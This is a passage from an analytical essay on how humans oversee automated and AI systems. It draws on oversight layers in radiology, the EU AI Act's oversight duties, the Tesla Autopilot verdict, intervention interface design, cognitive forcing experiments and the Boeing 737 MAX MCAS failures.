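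Gaube and colleagues divide oversight further into at least three layers. In real-time oversight, people correct or stop individual outputs before they cause harm. In systemic oversight, people look at many cases over days or weeks and change the AI system, the staff's training or the organisation of the work. In compliance oversight, people enforce laws and contracts. People in every layer go through the same cycle of monitoring, assessing the risk, deciding and intervening. They can also pass problems to another layer, as when an operator reports a fault that only a developer can fix.

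Their conditions for a successful intervention resemble Flemisch's rule. Overseers need the authority and skill to act, and they must understand the situation correctly. They must also be willing to act, which depends partly on whether they feel responsible, and coordinate with others who share the duty. The intervention must be feasible in the time available, and its drawbacks must be acceptable. To monitor the system, overseers must receive, notice and correctly interpret the relevant signals.

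The NTSB found failures at all three layers in the Tempe case, but only the operator received a criminal sentence. The operator failed at real-time oversight, the company failed to check its operators and its design, and the state failed to supervise the company.

Gaube and colleagues provide a template for recording who does what. Its users first describe the task, the AI system and its known failures, the people who work with it and how much discretion they have, and the organisation. For each layer of oversight, they then write down its purpose, its tools and how those can fail, and the overseers' competence, authority and duties. They also record reporting channels and go through the four steps of the cycle. Gaube and colleagues tried the template on hiring, air traffic control, insulin pumps and medical diagnosis, and it helped them notice dependencies and risks. They did not test whether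 organisations that use it have fewer accidents.

### An example: AI and head scans

In the diagnostic example, an AI system examines head CT scans for bleeding. It marks suspicious areas, gives a probability and moves scans that look urgent up the radiologists' worklist. The table's first four columns condense the entries by Gaube and colleagues, and the last column is an inference about what each group would need to know.

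| Layer | Who | What they watch | What they can do | What they need to know about the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The radiologist reporting on the scan | One patient's scan and the AI's output | Override or ignore the AI, seek a second opinion, alert the stroke team | Whether anyone has changed the software or restricted its use, and who collects reports of errors |
| Systemic | Senior radiologists, safety and quality teams, system designers | Alert rates, groups of similar errors, frequent overrides | Retrain the AI, change protocols or training, suspend use | Which errors radiologists correct without reporting, and how much time they have for each scan |
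| Compliance | Compliance officers, regulators, accreditation bodies | Audits, incident reports, departures from approved use | Demand retraining, restrict use, withdraw certification | How radiologists really use the system, and which faults the safety team already knows about |

Suppose the hospital installs a new scanner and the AI starts missing small bleeds. Over a month, five radiologists each spot one missed bleed and write a correct report. Their patients are unharmed, and each radiologist assumes the miss is an isolated error. A sixth radiologist, working through a long list, leaves an unflagged scan until last because the system has usually been right about which scans can wait. That patient has a bleed and gets treatment hours late.

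Each of the five radiologists handled their own case properly but didn't know that someone else needed to hear about it. In the example, radiologists document discrepancies if they are clinically significant and where local rules require it, so the safety team may not learn of a small miss that a radiologist caught in time unless the software logs every override. The sixth radiologist also needed to know that colleagues were finding misses. Night work complicates this further because the hospital may send scans to an outside company that uses a different AI system with different weaknesses.

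Gaube and colleagues are inconsistent about who the overseer is. A simplified version of their example treats the radiologist as a user and has a senior radiologist audit the decisions. In the full version, the reporting radiologist is the real-time overseer, so the same person uses the AI and checks it. That may be the only arrangement a hospital can afford, but the check is less independent because the radiologist has already seen the regions the AI highlighted. A hospital that fills in the template should record whether a second person sees a report before doctors act on it, because "human oversight" could describe either arrangement.

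### Do more layers make each person less careful?

One objection to dividing oversight is that people who know others are checking will check less themselves. Gaube and colleagues noted this risk in their hiring case, where responsibility could become diffuse between two designated overseers. They list the same risk for the teams that oversee the head-scan system over time, and for air traffic control they warn of unclear responsibilities between controllers and their supervisors. These warnings come from people filling in a form, not from measurements of behaviour.

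Experiments on shared monitoring give the objection more support. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and colleagues reported in 2000 that two-person crews were no better than individuals at avoiding automation bias in a simulated flight task. Dietlind Cymek found in 2018 that people monitoring an automated process with a partner checked it less often than people monitoring it alone. In Le's experiments with an artificial partner, people also felt less in control when the partner could have acted.

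But those studies gave two people the same job, or let either of them do it, whereas the people in Gaube's layers have different jobs. A safety team that reviews last month's scans can't catch tonight's missed bleed before it harms the patient. A radiologist who relaxes because of the safety team has misunderstood what the team does, and better information could correct that. Two colleagues who check the same thing have a harder problem, because each is right to think that the other might catch the error. So the evidence counts against adding a second person to do the same check, but it is less relevant to adding someone who does a different check. It would be useful to test layered teams directly by planting errors and comparing how many of them people catch with and without knowing what the other layers can see.

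Taking layers away is not a safe answer either. The NTSB concluded that removing the Volvo's own safety systems increased the risk of testing.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act, a 2024 law that sets stricter rules for "high-risk" uses of AI, assigns duties to organisations, not to overseers personally. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the Act's definitions. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses the system under its own authority. In the drone example, the manufacturer corresponds to the provider, the delivery company to the deployer, and the supervisor to neither.

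The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act. It entered into force on 27 July, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). It rewrote Article 4 and postponed Articles 14 and 26 without changing their wording.

| Article | Who must comply | Duty | Applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Providers and deployers of AI systems | Take measures to support the AI literacy of staff and others who use AI on their behalf | Now |
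| 14 | Providers of high-risk systems | Design the system so that people can oversee it effectively | From 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| 26 | Deployers of high-risk systems | Assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support | From 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |

Article 4 used to require organisations to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. They must now support its development, taking into account people's experience and the setting, but need not guarantee any particular level for any individual. The legislators said the stricter duty did not suit every organisation and burdened small ones.

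Article 14 more specifically requires the provider to enable overseers, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to understand the system's capacities and limits, monitor it for faults, interpret its output correctly, and remain aware of automation bias. Overseers must also be able to disregard or reverse an output and to stop the system safely. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other bodily features, at least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions. Separate checks are a sensible response to the risk that each person will leave the work to the other.

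Article 26 comes close to Flemisch's rule, since it requires overseers to have the competence, authority and support their duty calls for. A company that made someone an overseer without giving them the power to stop the system would have trouble complying. The article does not specify how an organisation should teach the necessary competence.

None of the three articles expressly requires an overseer to know who else oversees the system or what those people can see. The Act has detailed requirements for understanding the system but few for understanding one's own responsibility, which the tracing condition also requires. A hospital could formally meet its duties with radiologists who understand the AI well but have never heard of the safety team.

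### When and where the duties apply

The start date for the duties in Articles 14 and 26 depends on why a system counts as high-risk. For uses the Act lists directly, such as hiring, the duties start on 2 December 2027, and Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the same date. For AI in products already covered by certain EU safety laws, such as medical devices, they start on 2 August 2028. Legislators postponed the original general date of 2 August 2026 because the technical standards and national authorities that companies need weren't ready.

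According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), systems already on the market before the relevant date become subject to the high-risk rules only if someone substantially modifies them after it, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The exemption covers a whole type and model, so a maker that lawfully sold one unit before the deadline can go on selling identical ones afterwards. A private hospital could therefore buy a head-scan system in 2029 that isn't subject to the oversight duties.

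The Commission can also limit Article 14 for some product-related systems where another EU law gives equal or better protection. It cannot limit Article 26 under this power, so a hospital would still have to appoint competent overseers even if the manufacturer's duty to design for oversight were reduced.

These articles mostly don't cover cars and drones, which the Act leaves to EU vehicle and aviation laws. The Commission must take the high-risk requirements into account when it makes new rules under those laws. The 2026 amendments moved machinery into the same group. Anyone supervising a delivery drone in Europe would have to look to aviation rules for the details of their role, even though Article 14 describes their situation rather well.

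### Can overseers guard against their own bias?

Article 14's reference to automation bias has drawn particular criticism. The legal scholars Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier pointed out in 2025 that providers only have to enable awareness of the bias, while much of it comes from a system's design and the conditions in which people use it. For example, a provider can warn radiologists about the bias but can't control how many scans a hospital gives them. Laux and Ruschemeier also doubted that authorities could easily enforce a duty to enable awareness, and asked whether the Act should regulate the risk of bias directly. They proposed that the technical standards refer to current research on how people work with AI.

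In September 2025, the European Data Protection Supervisor, which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, published guidance on human oversight of automated decisions. It considered many common assumptions about oversight too optimistic and described practical measures for providers and deployers.

Awareness of automation bias has some value, since a person who has never heard of it has no reason to look for it. But when awareness is the main safeguard, an overseer who has signed a form confirming that they know about the bias becomes easier to blame for showing it, because the organisation can point to the form. This would create a moral crumple zone. Measures that don't depend on the overseer's self-control, such as shorter shifts, planted test errors or a second safety system, would fit better with the NTSB's findings about Uber, where complacency was predictable and the company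 had no effective countermeasures.

Gaube and colleagues add that regulators find it hard to test whether oversight works, because the legal criteria are difficult to measure. Until someone solves this, inspectors will probably look at job titles, training records and stop buttons, which an organisation can have even if nobody there is able to catch an error.

### How courts divide fault between driver and maker

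The criminal case over the Tempe crash could determine whether Vasquez had committed a crime, but not what share of the fault was hers. A civil jury can assign percentages of fault. No jury did so for that crash because Uber settled with Herzberg's relatives, but one did in *Benavides v. Tesla*.

In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot driver-assistance system engaged. He dropped his phone and bent down to pick it up. Electrek reported that the car ran a stop sign and a flashing red light at about 100 km/h and hit a parked car, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Autopilot had detected the stop sign, the parked car and one of the two pedestrians, according to Quimbee's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc.*

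In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible. The jury ordered Tesla to pay about $43 million in compensation and another $200 million in punitive damages, according to the Chinese news report *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (快科技, 2026). Judge Beth Bloom upheld the judgment on 20 February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit.

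This crash closely resembles the one in Tempe. Each driver was looking at or for a phone, and each car had detected something in its path before the driver did. Vasquez might be expected to face a stricter legal standard, since her job was to supervise a test vehicle and McGee was a customer. But the kind of case had a larger effect on the outcome, because the jury in a civil trial could hold the driver mainly responsible and still make the manufacturer pay.

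The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) relies on that division. The foundation, which supports Tesla in the appeal, argues that the company did nothing reprehensible enough to deserve punishment and that the jury found the driver primarily responsible. The second point is weak on its own. A share of fault measures how much of the harm the jury attributes to a party, while punitive damages depend on how badly that party behaved. A company could bear a small share of the fault for an accident and still have acted recklessly. Tesla's 33% share therefore doesn't settle whether it acted recklessly, which the court has to decide.

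The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have asked the court to overturn the judgment or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, which would reduce them to about 129 million dollars. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) lists the appeal as pending and records a broader argument from business groups that the court should reject any duty for carmakers to adopt safety features that are not standard in the industry. If the court agrees, manufacturers will have less legal reason to go beyond common practice in checking that drivers are watching the road, and more responsibility will stay with drivers, whose attention the automation tends to weaken.

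## What should the interface show people about their part?

A driver or an overseer can act only on what they know at the time, and much of that comes from a display, a sound or a warning light. Most displays show the state of the machine. Someone who shares an action with the machine also needs to know their own part in it: whether anything depends on them right now, whose earlier decisions they are working under, and what their choice will do after they have turned to something else.

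### Who is in control now?

A driver's duty changes with the level of driving automation. At Level 2 the driver must supervise the car and the road constantly, while at Level 3 the emphasis is on being ready to take over, according to *Personalized Classification of Scenario-Derived Operational Driver-State Classes from Non-Intrusive Wearable Signals*. A driver who mistakes Level 2 for Level 3 may be reading when they should be watching the road. A mode display should therefore state the person's duty and what will happen if they do nothing, instead of only naming the active feature, as "Lane assist on" does.

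When an automated system hands over control, the interface should help the person understand the situation as well as signal the transfer. In the simulator experiment in *Highly automated driving*, a Level 3 car that met a situation it could not manage showed an alert on a side screen and played an audio prompt. The driver, who might have been reading a text on that screen, had eight seconds to press a pedal, turn the wheel or push a button. The driver then stayed in charge until they switched the automation back on. This procedure makes clear who is driving, but a driver can press a pedal without knowing what went wrong. Research reviewed in *ELI*, a paper on a conversational driving assistant, indicates that a fast takeover is not necessarily a good one, because people may take control before they understand the traffic or the reason for the request. A company that measures only reaction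 times would not find out whether drivers had understood either.

Some designs help the driver understand the situation sooner. *Asynchrony of directional auditory warnings and visual information* suggests that a warning may work better if it directs the driver's attention to a particular place than if it only alerts them to a hazard. Some displays show the obstacles the car has detected, its planned path and possible alternatives before the driver needs to take over. Some steering wheels push back when the driver steers differently from the system.

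That push is useful because it can be hard to tell a person's actions from a machine's when both act at the same moment. In *Towards Understanding the Design of Intertwined Human-computer Integrations*, Mueller, Semertzidis and colleagues (2023) discuss devices that move a user's body while the user is moving it too, often leaving it unclear who contributed what. They treat the user's awareness of the machine's contribution as something a designer can raise or lower. A drawing program does no harm by smoothing a shaky line without showing the correction, but Drone 7's software corrected for drift unnoticed for several minutes, and those corrections were the first sign of trouble. If the supervisor's screen had shown how much the software was correcting the drone's course, she might have looked at it before the alarm.

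Buttons also affect what people think their job is. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) describes workshops in which 12 people with grading experience oversaw an AI system that had marked students' tests. Most began by regrading every test and comparing their grades with the AI's, which they found inefficient. One participant knew that the job was oversight but fell back into old grading habits because of how the answers were laid out. When four groups designed their own screens on paper, two left out the accept-or-reject decision for each test and kept a single button for finishing. The researchers suggest offering a "change grading" button without an "accept" button.

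If grades count without the overseer's approval, an "accept" button under each one is misleading because it implies that the grade won't count until someone clicks. The screens without this button were paper sketches, and nobody tested whether they help overseers catch more errors. Without the button, the software would also have to record which tests the overseer opened, or nobody could tell a grade the overseer had checked from one they had never seen.

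### Which earlier settings led here?

Schmidt and Herrmann (2017), in *Intervention User Interfaces*, point out that several parties set an automated system's behaviour in advance: developers, installers, service providers, users and sometimes a learning algorithm. The person on duty sees only the combined result. Their example is truck drivers who switch off the automatic braking that keeps a safe distance, forget to switch it on again, and regularly cause motorway accidents. The drivers want to override the system briefly, but the switch leaves it off until they turn it back on.

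One remedy is to let exceptions expire. Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, illustrates this with an office coffee machine whose knob changes the amount of water for one cup, so the next person still gets the usual coffee. If the knob changed every later cup as well, whoever turned it would be reconfiguring the machine for colleagues who didn't know anyone had changed it. Herrmann would let people choose explicitly between changing one cup and changing all later ones. For the trucks, he proposes a button that suspends the braking system for a preset time and signals when it is active again.

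Herrmann requires an intervention interface to make clear to the person who starts an intervention, and to everyone it affects, when it begins and ends. Nobody should have to remember the system's earlier state. The system must document interventions and their effects, and employees should be able to add their reasons.

A useful record of a lasting change would include the old and new values, the date, the reason, and the name of the person who made the change. The reason is probably the most important of these, and it is easy to leave out. A supervisor learns little from reading that the wind threshold is now higher, but if she also reads that her colleague raised it to reduce false alarms, she can ask what else the alert was for. With the name, she also knows whom to ask. The operator in the cheese factory needed to know this when an alert came for a tank that the shift supervisor had just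 filled.

Showing people every setting could overload them. A drone may have hundreds, and a supervisor who has to read them all will read none properly. Schmidt and Herrmann describe this as a dilemma: automated systems should demand little attention, but feedback works by attracting it. Showing only recent changes helps, but somebody still has to decide which changes are important. The colleague, who thought the alert was a nuisance, would probably have marked the change as minor. A fixed rule that automatically shows each person any change affecting their warnings, time or options would be safer.

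### What can still be changed, and until when?

Schmidt and Herrmann define an intervention as something a user does while an automated system is running that diverts it from its predefined behaviour. An interface for this purpose should let people keep an eye on the process without much effort, suggest ways to intervene, and provide controls that work immediately. They propose six principles:

- users can predict what the system will do
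- they can see their options for intervening
- they can explore an intervention safely before relying on it
- they can easily reverse both automated actions and their own
- the system demands as little attention as possible
- the display makes clear how people and the machine share control

Herrmann extends the idea from physical processes, such as parking, to individual decisions, such as an AI system's order for a warehouse. He wants an option between shutting a system down and letting it run. Restarting after an emergency stop can be slow and expensive, so people tend to avoid stopping a process even when they would rather change it. With such an option, a driver watching a car park itself might pause it while small children walk past, steer by hand around tree roots, or make it turn back earlier this once. Herrmann sorts interventions into six levels by how much planning they take. At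 the top level, a person changes several connected processes and must consider side effects, for example when delaying a home's energy-hungry appliances until the sun is out.

Schmidt and Herrmann accept that some actions can't be undone, but suggest that people may still be able to reverse their impact. For example, a supervisor can't reverse a landing, but she can send someone to collect the drone. For fast processes, the interface should also show a deadline for each option, because a landing spot the drone can reach now may be out of reach in five seconds.

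A screen can also offer choices that aren't real, which may leave people feeling responsible for a crash they couldn't have prevented, as in the drone experiment with greyed-out options. It should therefore show only the options that can still work, and make clear when only one or none is left. Even a working button may not give people a real choice if using it gets them into trouble. Herrmann observes that many employees will dare to reject an AI system's result only if their organisation protects them for doing so.

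Nobody has tested these requirements as a whole. Herrmann derives them mainly from established design rules and worked examples, and concedes that no complete intervention interface exists, only single features such as the party button on a heating system. He also considers laboratory tests difficult, because people intervene in rare situations that researchers can't anticipate or systematically reproduce. This seems too pessimistic, since flight instructors routinely stage rare failures in simulators, and a researcher could stage a wind alarm in the same way.

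### What will follow later or elsewhere?

An interface can show people the later effects of a choice by replaying past cases under the new setting. In Herrmann's example, an AI system warns that an industrial pump needs replacing because its pressure fluctuates. The operator suspects that the warning threshold is too low. Before relying on a higher one, she can look up old cases in which the warning was correct and check whether the system would still have given it.

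The drone company could have done this for the wind alert by replaying last month's flights. The replay would have shown the colleague how many false alarms and how many useful warnings the higher threshold removed. This method covers only situations that have already occurred, so a month without strong wind would make almost any threshold look safe.

A preview can also show effects on other people. The grading study suggests that when an overseer changes the marking scheme, the screen should immediately show the overall effect, for example on the distribution of points. Someone correcting one harsh grade would then see that the new rule also fails four other students.

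Previews and explanations are also machine output, so people can trust them too much. Earlier experiments summarised in *AI Watchdog* (2026) found that explanations can make people more likely to accept an AI system's recommendation even when it is wrong. Across five studies with 731 participants, explanations reduced this overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than working it out from scratch. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), different kinds of explanation changed how much people relied on an AI system but not how accurate their decisions were. People relied on it more when it was right than when it was wrong, and this difference was especially clear when they saw its prediction without an explanation.

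The user should be able to check a preview at a glance. A camera picture of the landing spot next to the current wind speed is better than a written argument that the spot is safe.

The wording of advice also affects people's decisions. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* reports an experiment in which 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts decided whether to send medical help or the police to a mental health crisis. Without AI advice, their decisions were unbiased. When a biased system recommended an action, both groups chose the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. When the advice was a descriptive flag instead of a recommendation, people kept to their original, unbiased decisions. This supports giving overseers facts, such as "wind above limit", instead of instructions. But people can easily set a flag aside, so they may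 also miss the benefit of good advice, and the factory inspectors with an accurate system already followed it too little.

### Should people have to think before they commit?

Designers can also build in a step that a person must complete before continuing, such as making their own judgement before they see the machine's. Researchers call this a cognitive forcing function. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) found that such steps reduced overreliance on AI advice more than explanations did. It also found a trade-off between how well people performed with a system and how much they trusted and liked it. People who enjoy effortful thinking benefited most, though they may need the help least.

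*Think Before You Accept* (Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec, 2026) tested a simple version in a university data science course. Students wrote a short research proposal and received eight AI suggestions for improving it. Four were sound and four had deliberate flaws, such as an invented theory with fictitious references. All 129 students in the main comparison accepted or rejected each suggestion, and about half also had to write a reason for every decision.

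| | Decision only | Decision with a written reason |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed suggestions accepted | 65% | 41% |
| Sound suggestions accepted | 81% | 86% |
| Students who accepted all eight | 31% | 16% |
| Median time, students who accepted all eight | 53 seconds | 123 seconds |
| Median time, other students | 121 seconds | 297 seconds |

The students who gave reasons accepted the sound suggestions at least as often as the other students, so they had not simply become more suspicious. But they took more than twice as long and still accepted two in five of the flawed suggestions. The difference between the groups in how many students accepted everything was not statistically significant. Many of the reasons were empty, such as "it's reasonable", and some students rejected all the flawed suggestions with the same few words. A written reason is therefore weak evidence that someone has thought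 carefully.

Half of the suggestions in this experiment were bad, far more than in most working systems. An overseer who sees one error in a thousand decisions would have to write 999 reasons for agreeing, and would probably soon start pasting the same one each time. The experiment was a single classroom exercise, so it can't show how quickly the effect wears off.

A prompt may add less time overall if it comes early. In *Who Thinks First?* (2026), Su, Rimell and colleagues had 398 people write an essay about the four-day working week and then look for errors in AI-written passages on the same topic. In one group, an AI assistant would write text for people only after they had stated their own position and supported it with at least one claim. These people spent longer on their essays and reported more effort than people with an ordinary chatbot, but they checked the passages faster. Total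 time did not differ significantly between the groups.

Su and colleagues also tested whether the delay alone explained this. Another group got the same writing help after a matching wait, regardless of what they had written by then. This group was slower at checking the passages and no better at finding the errors. However, Su and colleagues recruited the group later instead of assigning people to it at random, which weakens the comparison.

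The choice of question also affects how well people check an AI system's work. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), an AI system showed 214 participants a plan for a writing task along with its draft. Some participants had to identify assumptions in the plan's steps. Others picked the most critical step and considered what would happen if it changed or failed. Those who looked for assumptions accepted faulty work less often than those who considered what-if questions.

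But neither group differed significantly from people who had no prompt. In a further analysis that adjusted for personal traits and the task, the odds of a correct assessment were less than half as high with the assumptions prompt as with none. The study gives a reason to prefer one prompt over the other if an interface must use one, but no reason to think that either helps. Participants rated the two prompts together as more helpful than either alone, although the combination did not clearly improve their judgement, so a company that chose prompts by asking staff which they liked could easily choose badly.

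Other trials found no benefit. *AI Watchdog* reports an experiment with 373 people in which three kinds of forcing step failed to reduce bias from AI advice in psychiatric decisions about the risk of violence. *A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias* found that the tool seemed to improve doctors' reasoning in interviews where they thought aloud, but a randomised comparison didn't confirm it. Participants engaged poorly with the tool when nobody was watching, so the researchers couldn't tell whether the tool or the trial had failed. *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) cites chatbot research finding that too little friction led users to skim and too much burdened them needlessly.

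On this evidence, a compulsory question is justified when a decision is rare, has lasting effects and leaves time to think. The colleague's change to the wind threshold meets all three conditions. A text box would be dangerous during a landing with ten seconds left, because the person would have too little time to think.

### What came of earlier interventions?

Overseers who never learn what their corrections achieved can't improve those corrections and may stop believing that they matter. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-month study of eight university tutors who oversaw an AI learning assistant used by 159 statistics students. Each tutor had to review at least five anonymised conversations a week and write down how the assistant should have behaved. The researchers sat in on weekly meetings, held two workshops and gave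 the tutors four questionnaires.

At the first workshop, after six weeks, tutors described the work as boring and repetitive. Seven of the eight questioned whether their reviews had any effect. In week 9 the researchers introduced six changes, five to the screen and one to the assistant.

| Change | What it gave the tutors | What came of it |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation filter | A choice of which chats to review, for example by length | Tutors valued it highly, though the work stayed repetitive |
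| Peer sharing | A page for discussing chats with other tutors | Tutors valued the sense of community |
| Feedback inbox | Comments on their own reviews | Welcome, but one tutor wanted comments more often and in real time |
| Save for later | A place to keep chats for another time | Tutors said little about it, but one used it to raise cases with colleagues |
| Student messaging | A way to write to the student in a chat | Some tutors could intervene more directly, but students couldn't reply |
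| Change to the assistant | Shorter explanations and less revealing hints, based on the tutors' reviews | The purpose of the work became clearer, but tutors wanted such changes continuously |

By the second workshop, all eight tutors had raised doubts about their impact, because the team used their reviews to change the assistant only once during the term. The lecturer wanted to establish the quality of the reviews before letting them affect students, so for the rest of the term even an excellent review did not change the assistant.

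Faas and colleagues conclude that this is a problem with the oversight, not with the interface. Better graphics can't show how an intervention affects the system's later behaviour and the people involved if nothing connects them. The study found a similar gap when tutors disagreed about how the assistant should behave. One tutor even noticed judging the same behaviour in opposite ways in two chats. An interface can reveal such disagreements, but someone on the teaching team has to set the standard.

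The study was small and had no comparison group, the tutors used the new screen for only about three weeks at the end of term, and all six changes were introduced together, so it can't establish how much each one helped. The main conclusion depends less on the numbers, since no display can truthfully report an effect that doesn't exist. The questionnaire results show how easy this is to overlook. Seven of the eight tutors rated their mastery of the task higher than before, and the other gave the same rating. But those ratings were based on questions about whether they got feedback on their performance and had clear goals, and a person can have both without having any effect on the outcome.

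The interface could still have addressed the tutors' doubt with a line under each review, such as "stored, not yet used to change the assistant". Tutors might have found this discouraging, but they would have known whom to press for a decision. An overseer who wrongly believes that a report has fixed a fault is in a worse position, because they may stop looking for the fault.

### A screen for the drone supervisor

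The supervisor's screen has to be useful in the few minutes at the start of a shift, during long stretches when little happens, and in the ten seconds she has when something does. The details in this design are invented.

| When | Item | What the screen shows |
|---|---|---|
| Start of shift | Changes that affect her | "Wind alert threshold raised three weeks ago, to reduce false alarms. You no longer get a minute's warning before a wind handover." The colleague's name and number are beside it. |
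| Start of shift | One question | "How much warning will you get before a wind handover?" She answers before she takes over the drones. |
| Quiet flight | One line per drone | "Drone 7: flying itself. Lands in the customer's garden in 3 minutes unless you change this." |
| Quiet flight | Effort to stay on course | A bar that fills as the drone corrects for drift. Above a set level, the drone moves to the top of the list, with the previous shift's note attached. |
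| Alarm | Her duty and the default | "Drone 7: choose a landing spot. Wind above limit. No answer in 10 seconds: lands where it is." The sound comes from the side of the desk where drone 7 is displayed. |
| Alarm | Landing spots | Only those the drone can still reach, each with its wind speed, a picture, the area the camera can't see, and the seconds left to choose it. |
| After her choice | What she can still change | "You can pick another spot for 15 seconds." After the landing: "Call the customer" and "Send a collection team". |
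| When things are calm | The record | The settings in force, the options she had, the seconds available and her choice, filled in automatically. She adds her reason. |
| Following days | What came of it | "No damage. Your report about the missing warning is with the safety manager, who has not decided yet." |

The question at the start of the shift is the only compulsory prompt. It appears only when a change affects her, because she would soon answer a daily question without thinking. The list of landing spots has no "recommended" label, so that she looks at the pictures first. Before leaving the label off, the company should check whether the software chooses spots much better than she does, because omitting it would then be risky. If only one spot is within reach, the screen shows only that one, and the record states that she had no alternative so that an investigator doesn't mistake her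 click for a free choice.

Much of what she needs has to come through the settings page her colleague used. When the colleague changed the wind threshold, the page should have replayed recent flights with the new setting and shown the effect, such as 40 fewer false alarms but no early warning before any of the three handovers. It should have prompted the colleague for a reason, sent the change to every supervisor it affected, and restored the old threshold after two weeks unless someone renewed the new one. It should also have notified the supervisors of that restoration, since by then they might have been relying on the new setting.

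The company could test this in a simulator. It could change the threshold for two groups of supervisors, give only one group the new screen, and count how many in each group notice the change before the alarm and how many choose a safe spot after it. If most people with the new screen still choose unsafe spots, the problem is the ten seconds or the twelve drones. The company would then have to give each supervisor fewer drones, or have the drone wait for an answer somewhere it can safely hover in that wind.

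## What should training teach people about their part?

A simulator test of the drone supervisors would mislead the company if it left out some of the alarms that sound in a real emergency. Boeing made this mistake with its 737 MAX airliner. Two of these aircraft crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. On both flights, software that most of the aircraft's pilots had never heard of kept pushing the nose down.

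### What nobody told the pilots

The software was the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). Boeing added it because the MAX's engines, which were larger than those on earlier 737s, tended to raise the nose when the aircraft met the oncoming air at a steep angle (a high angle of attack). According to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), MCAS operated only when pilots were flying by hand with the flaps retracted. If a sensor's angle reading was too high, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to lower the nose. Pilots could stop or reverse this with switches on the control wheel, but MCAS started again five seconds later if the reading stayed high.

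MCAS used only one of the aircraft's two sensors at a time, and on both accident flights that sensor gave a false reading. The same reading set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and made the captain's speed and altitude displays disagree with the first officer's. While dealing with these warnings, the pilots in Indonesia faced more than 20 nose-down movements in about six minutes.

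Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise such a movement as a runaway stabiliser, an emergency they already knew, and follow the usual procedure. US guidance allowed about four seconds for this. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) cites an international review that found no studies supporting the guidance on reaction times. The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report, but it draws heavily on Boeing's documents. These show that in 2012 one pilot in Boeing's simulator took more than ten seconds to react and found the result "catastrophic". An engineer then asked colleagues whether pilots with training and knowledge of the system would react quickly enough.

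When Boeing tested pilots' reactions, it moved the stabiliser without simulating a faulty sensor, so the test pilots didn't face the stick shaker or the conflicting displays. The NTSB looked at the two accident flights and an earlier flight with the same fault, and found that none of the three crews reacted as Boeing had assumed.

Boeing also wanted pilots to be able to move to the MAX without simulator training. In 2013 its staff decided not to present MCAS as a new function, partly because doing so might have meant more training. On 30 March 2016, managers approved a redesign that let MCAS act at lower speeds and gave it more power over the stabiliser. A few hours later, Boeing's chief technical pilot asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual, saying it worked only far outside normal flight. The FAA agreed. The House committee could not establish whether anyone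 had told the chief technical pilot about the redesign.

A pilot could therefore have passed every course without knowing that MCAS existed. World of Aviation reported that Indonesian investigators listed the missing guidance as a contributing factor in the first crash. The people who decided what pilots would learn may also have lacked information. Course writers need to hear about a design change as soon as the engineers approve it.

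### How the system works and where it fails

The EU's AI Act will require overseers to be competent but leaves organisations to decide what to teach them. The 737 MAX case suggests four subjects: how the system works and fails, how the trainee's actions combine with other people's, how to take over and hand over control, and when to refuse or escalate. The exercises suggested here are invented.

To understand a system's failures, trainees need to know what each function measures and what else will go wrong if that measurement is false. For example, an instructor could say that a drone's wind sensor is stuck at a low reading and, before the simulation starts, have the trainee write down which alarms will sound, which will stay silent and what the drone will do if nobody responds. A pilot who had done this exercise with a faulty angle-of-attack sensor would have seen the nose-down movements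 and the stick shaker occur together.

The instructor should run the exercise on the real software, because manuals can be wrong. An August 2018 manual at Lion Air, the airline in the Indonesian crash, described an alert for when the two sensors disagreed. Boeing had known for a year that this alert didn't work on most of the fleet, including Lion Air's aircraft.

### How other people's actions combine with the trainee's

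Reconstructing an incident from several people's positions can show trainees how reasonable actions can together cause an accident. On the day before the Indonesian crash, a different crew flew the same aircraft with the same fault. A third pilot travelling in the cockpit worked out what was happening and told them to cut the electric power to the stabiliser, and they landed safely. The captain then wrote some of the warnings in the maintenance log but didn't mention the stabiliser or the switches that had stopped it.

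| Position | What the person did | What the next person did not learn |
|---|---|---|
| Boeing's chief technical pilot, 2016 | Asked the FAA to let Boeing remove MCAS from the manual | That MCAS existed |
| Mechanic, the day before the crash | Fitted a refurbished sensor | That the sensor was wrongly calibrated |
| Captain of the earlier flight | Landed safely and logged the speed and altitude warnings | That the stabiliser had moved by itself, and which switches stopped it |
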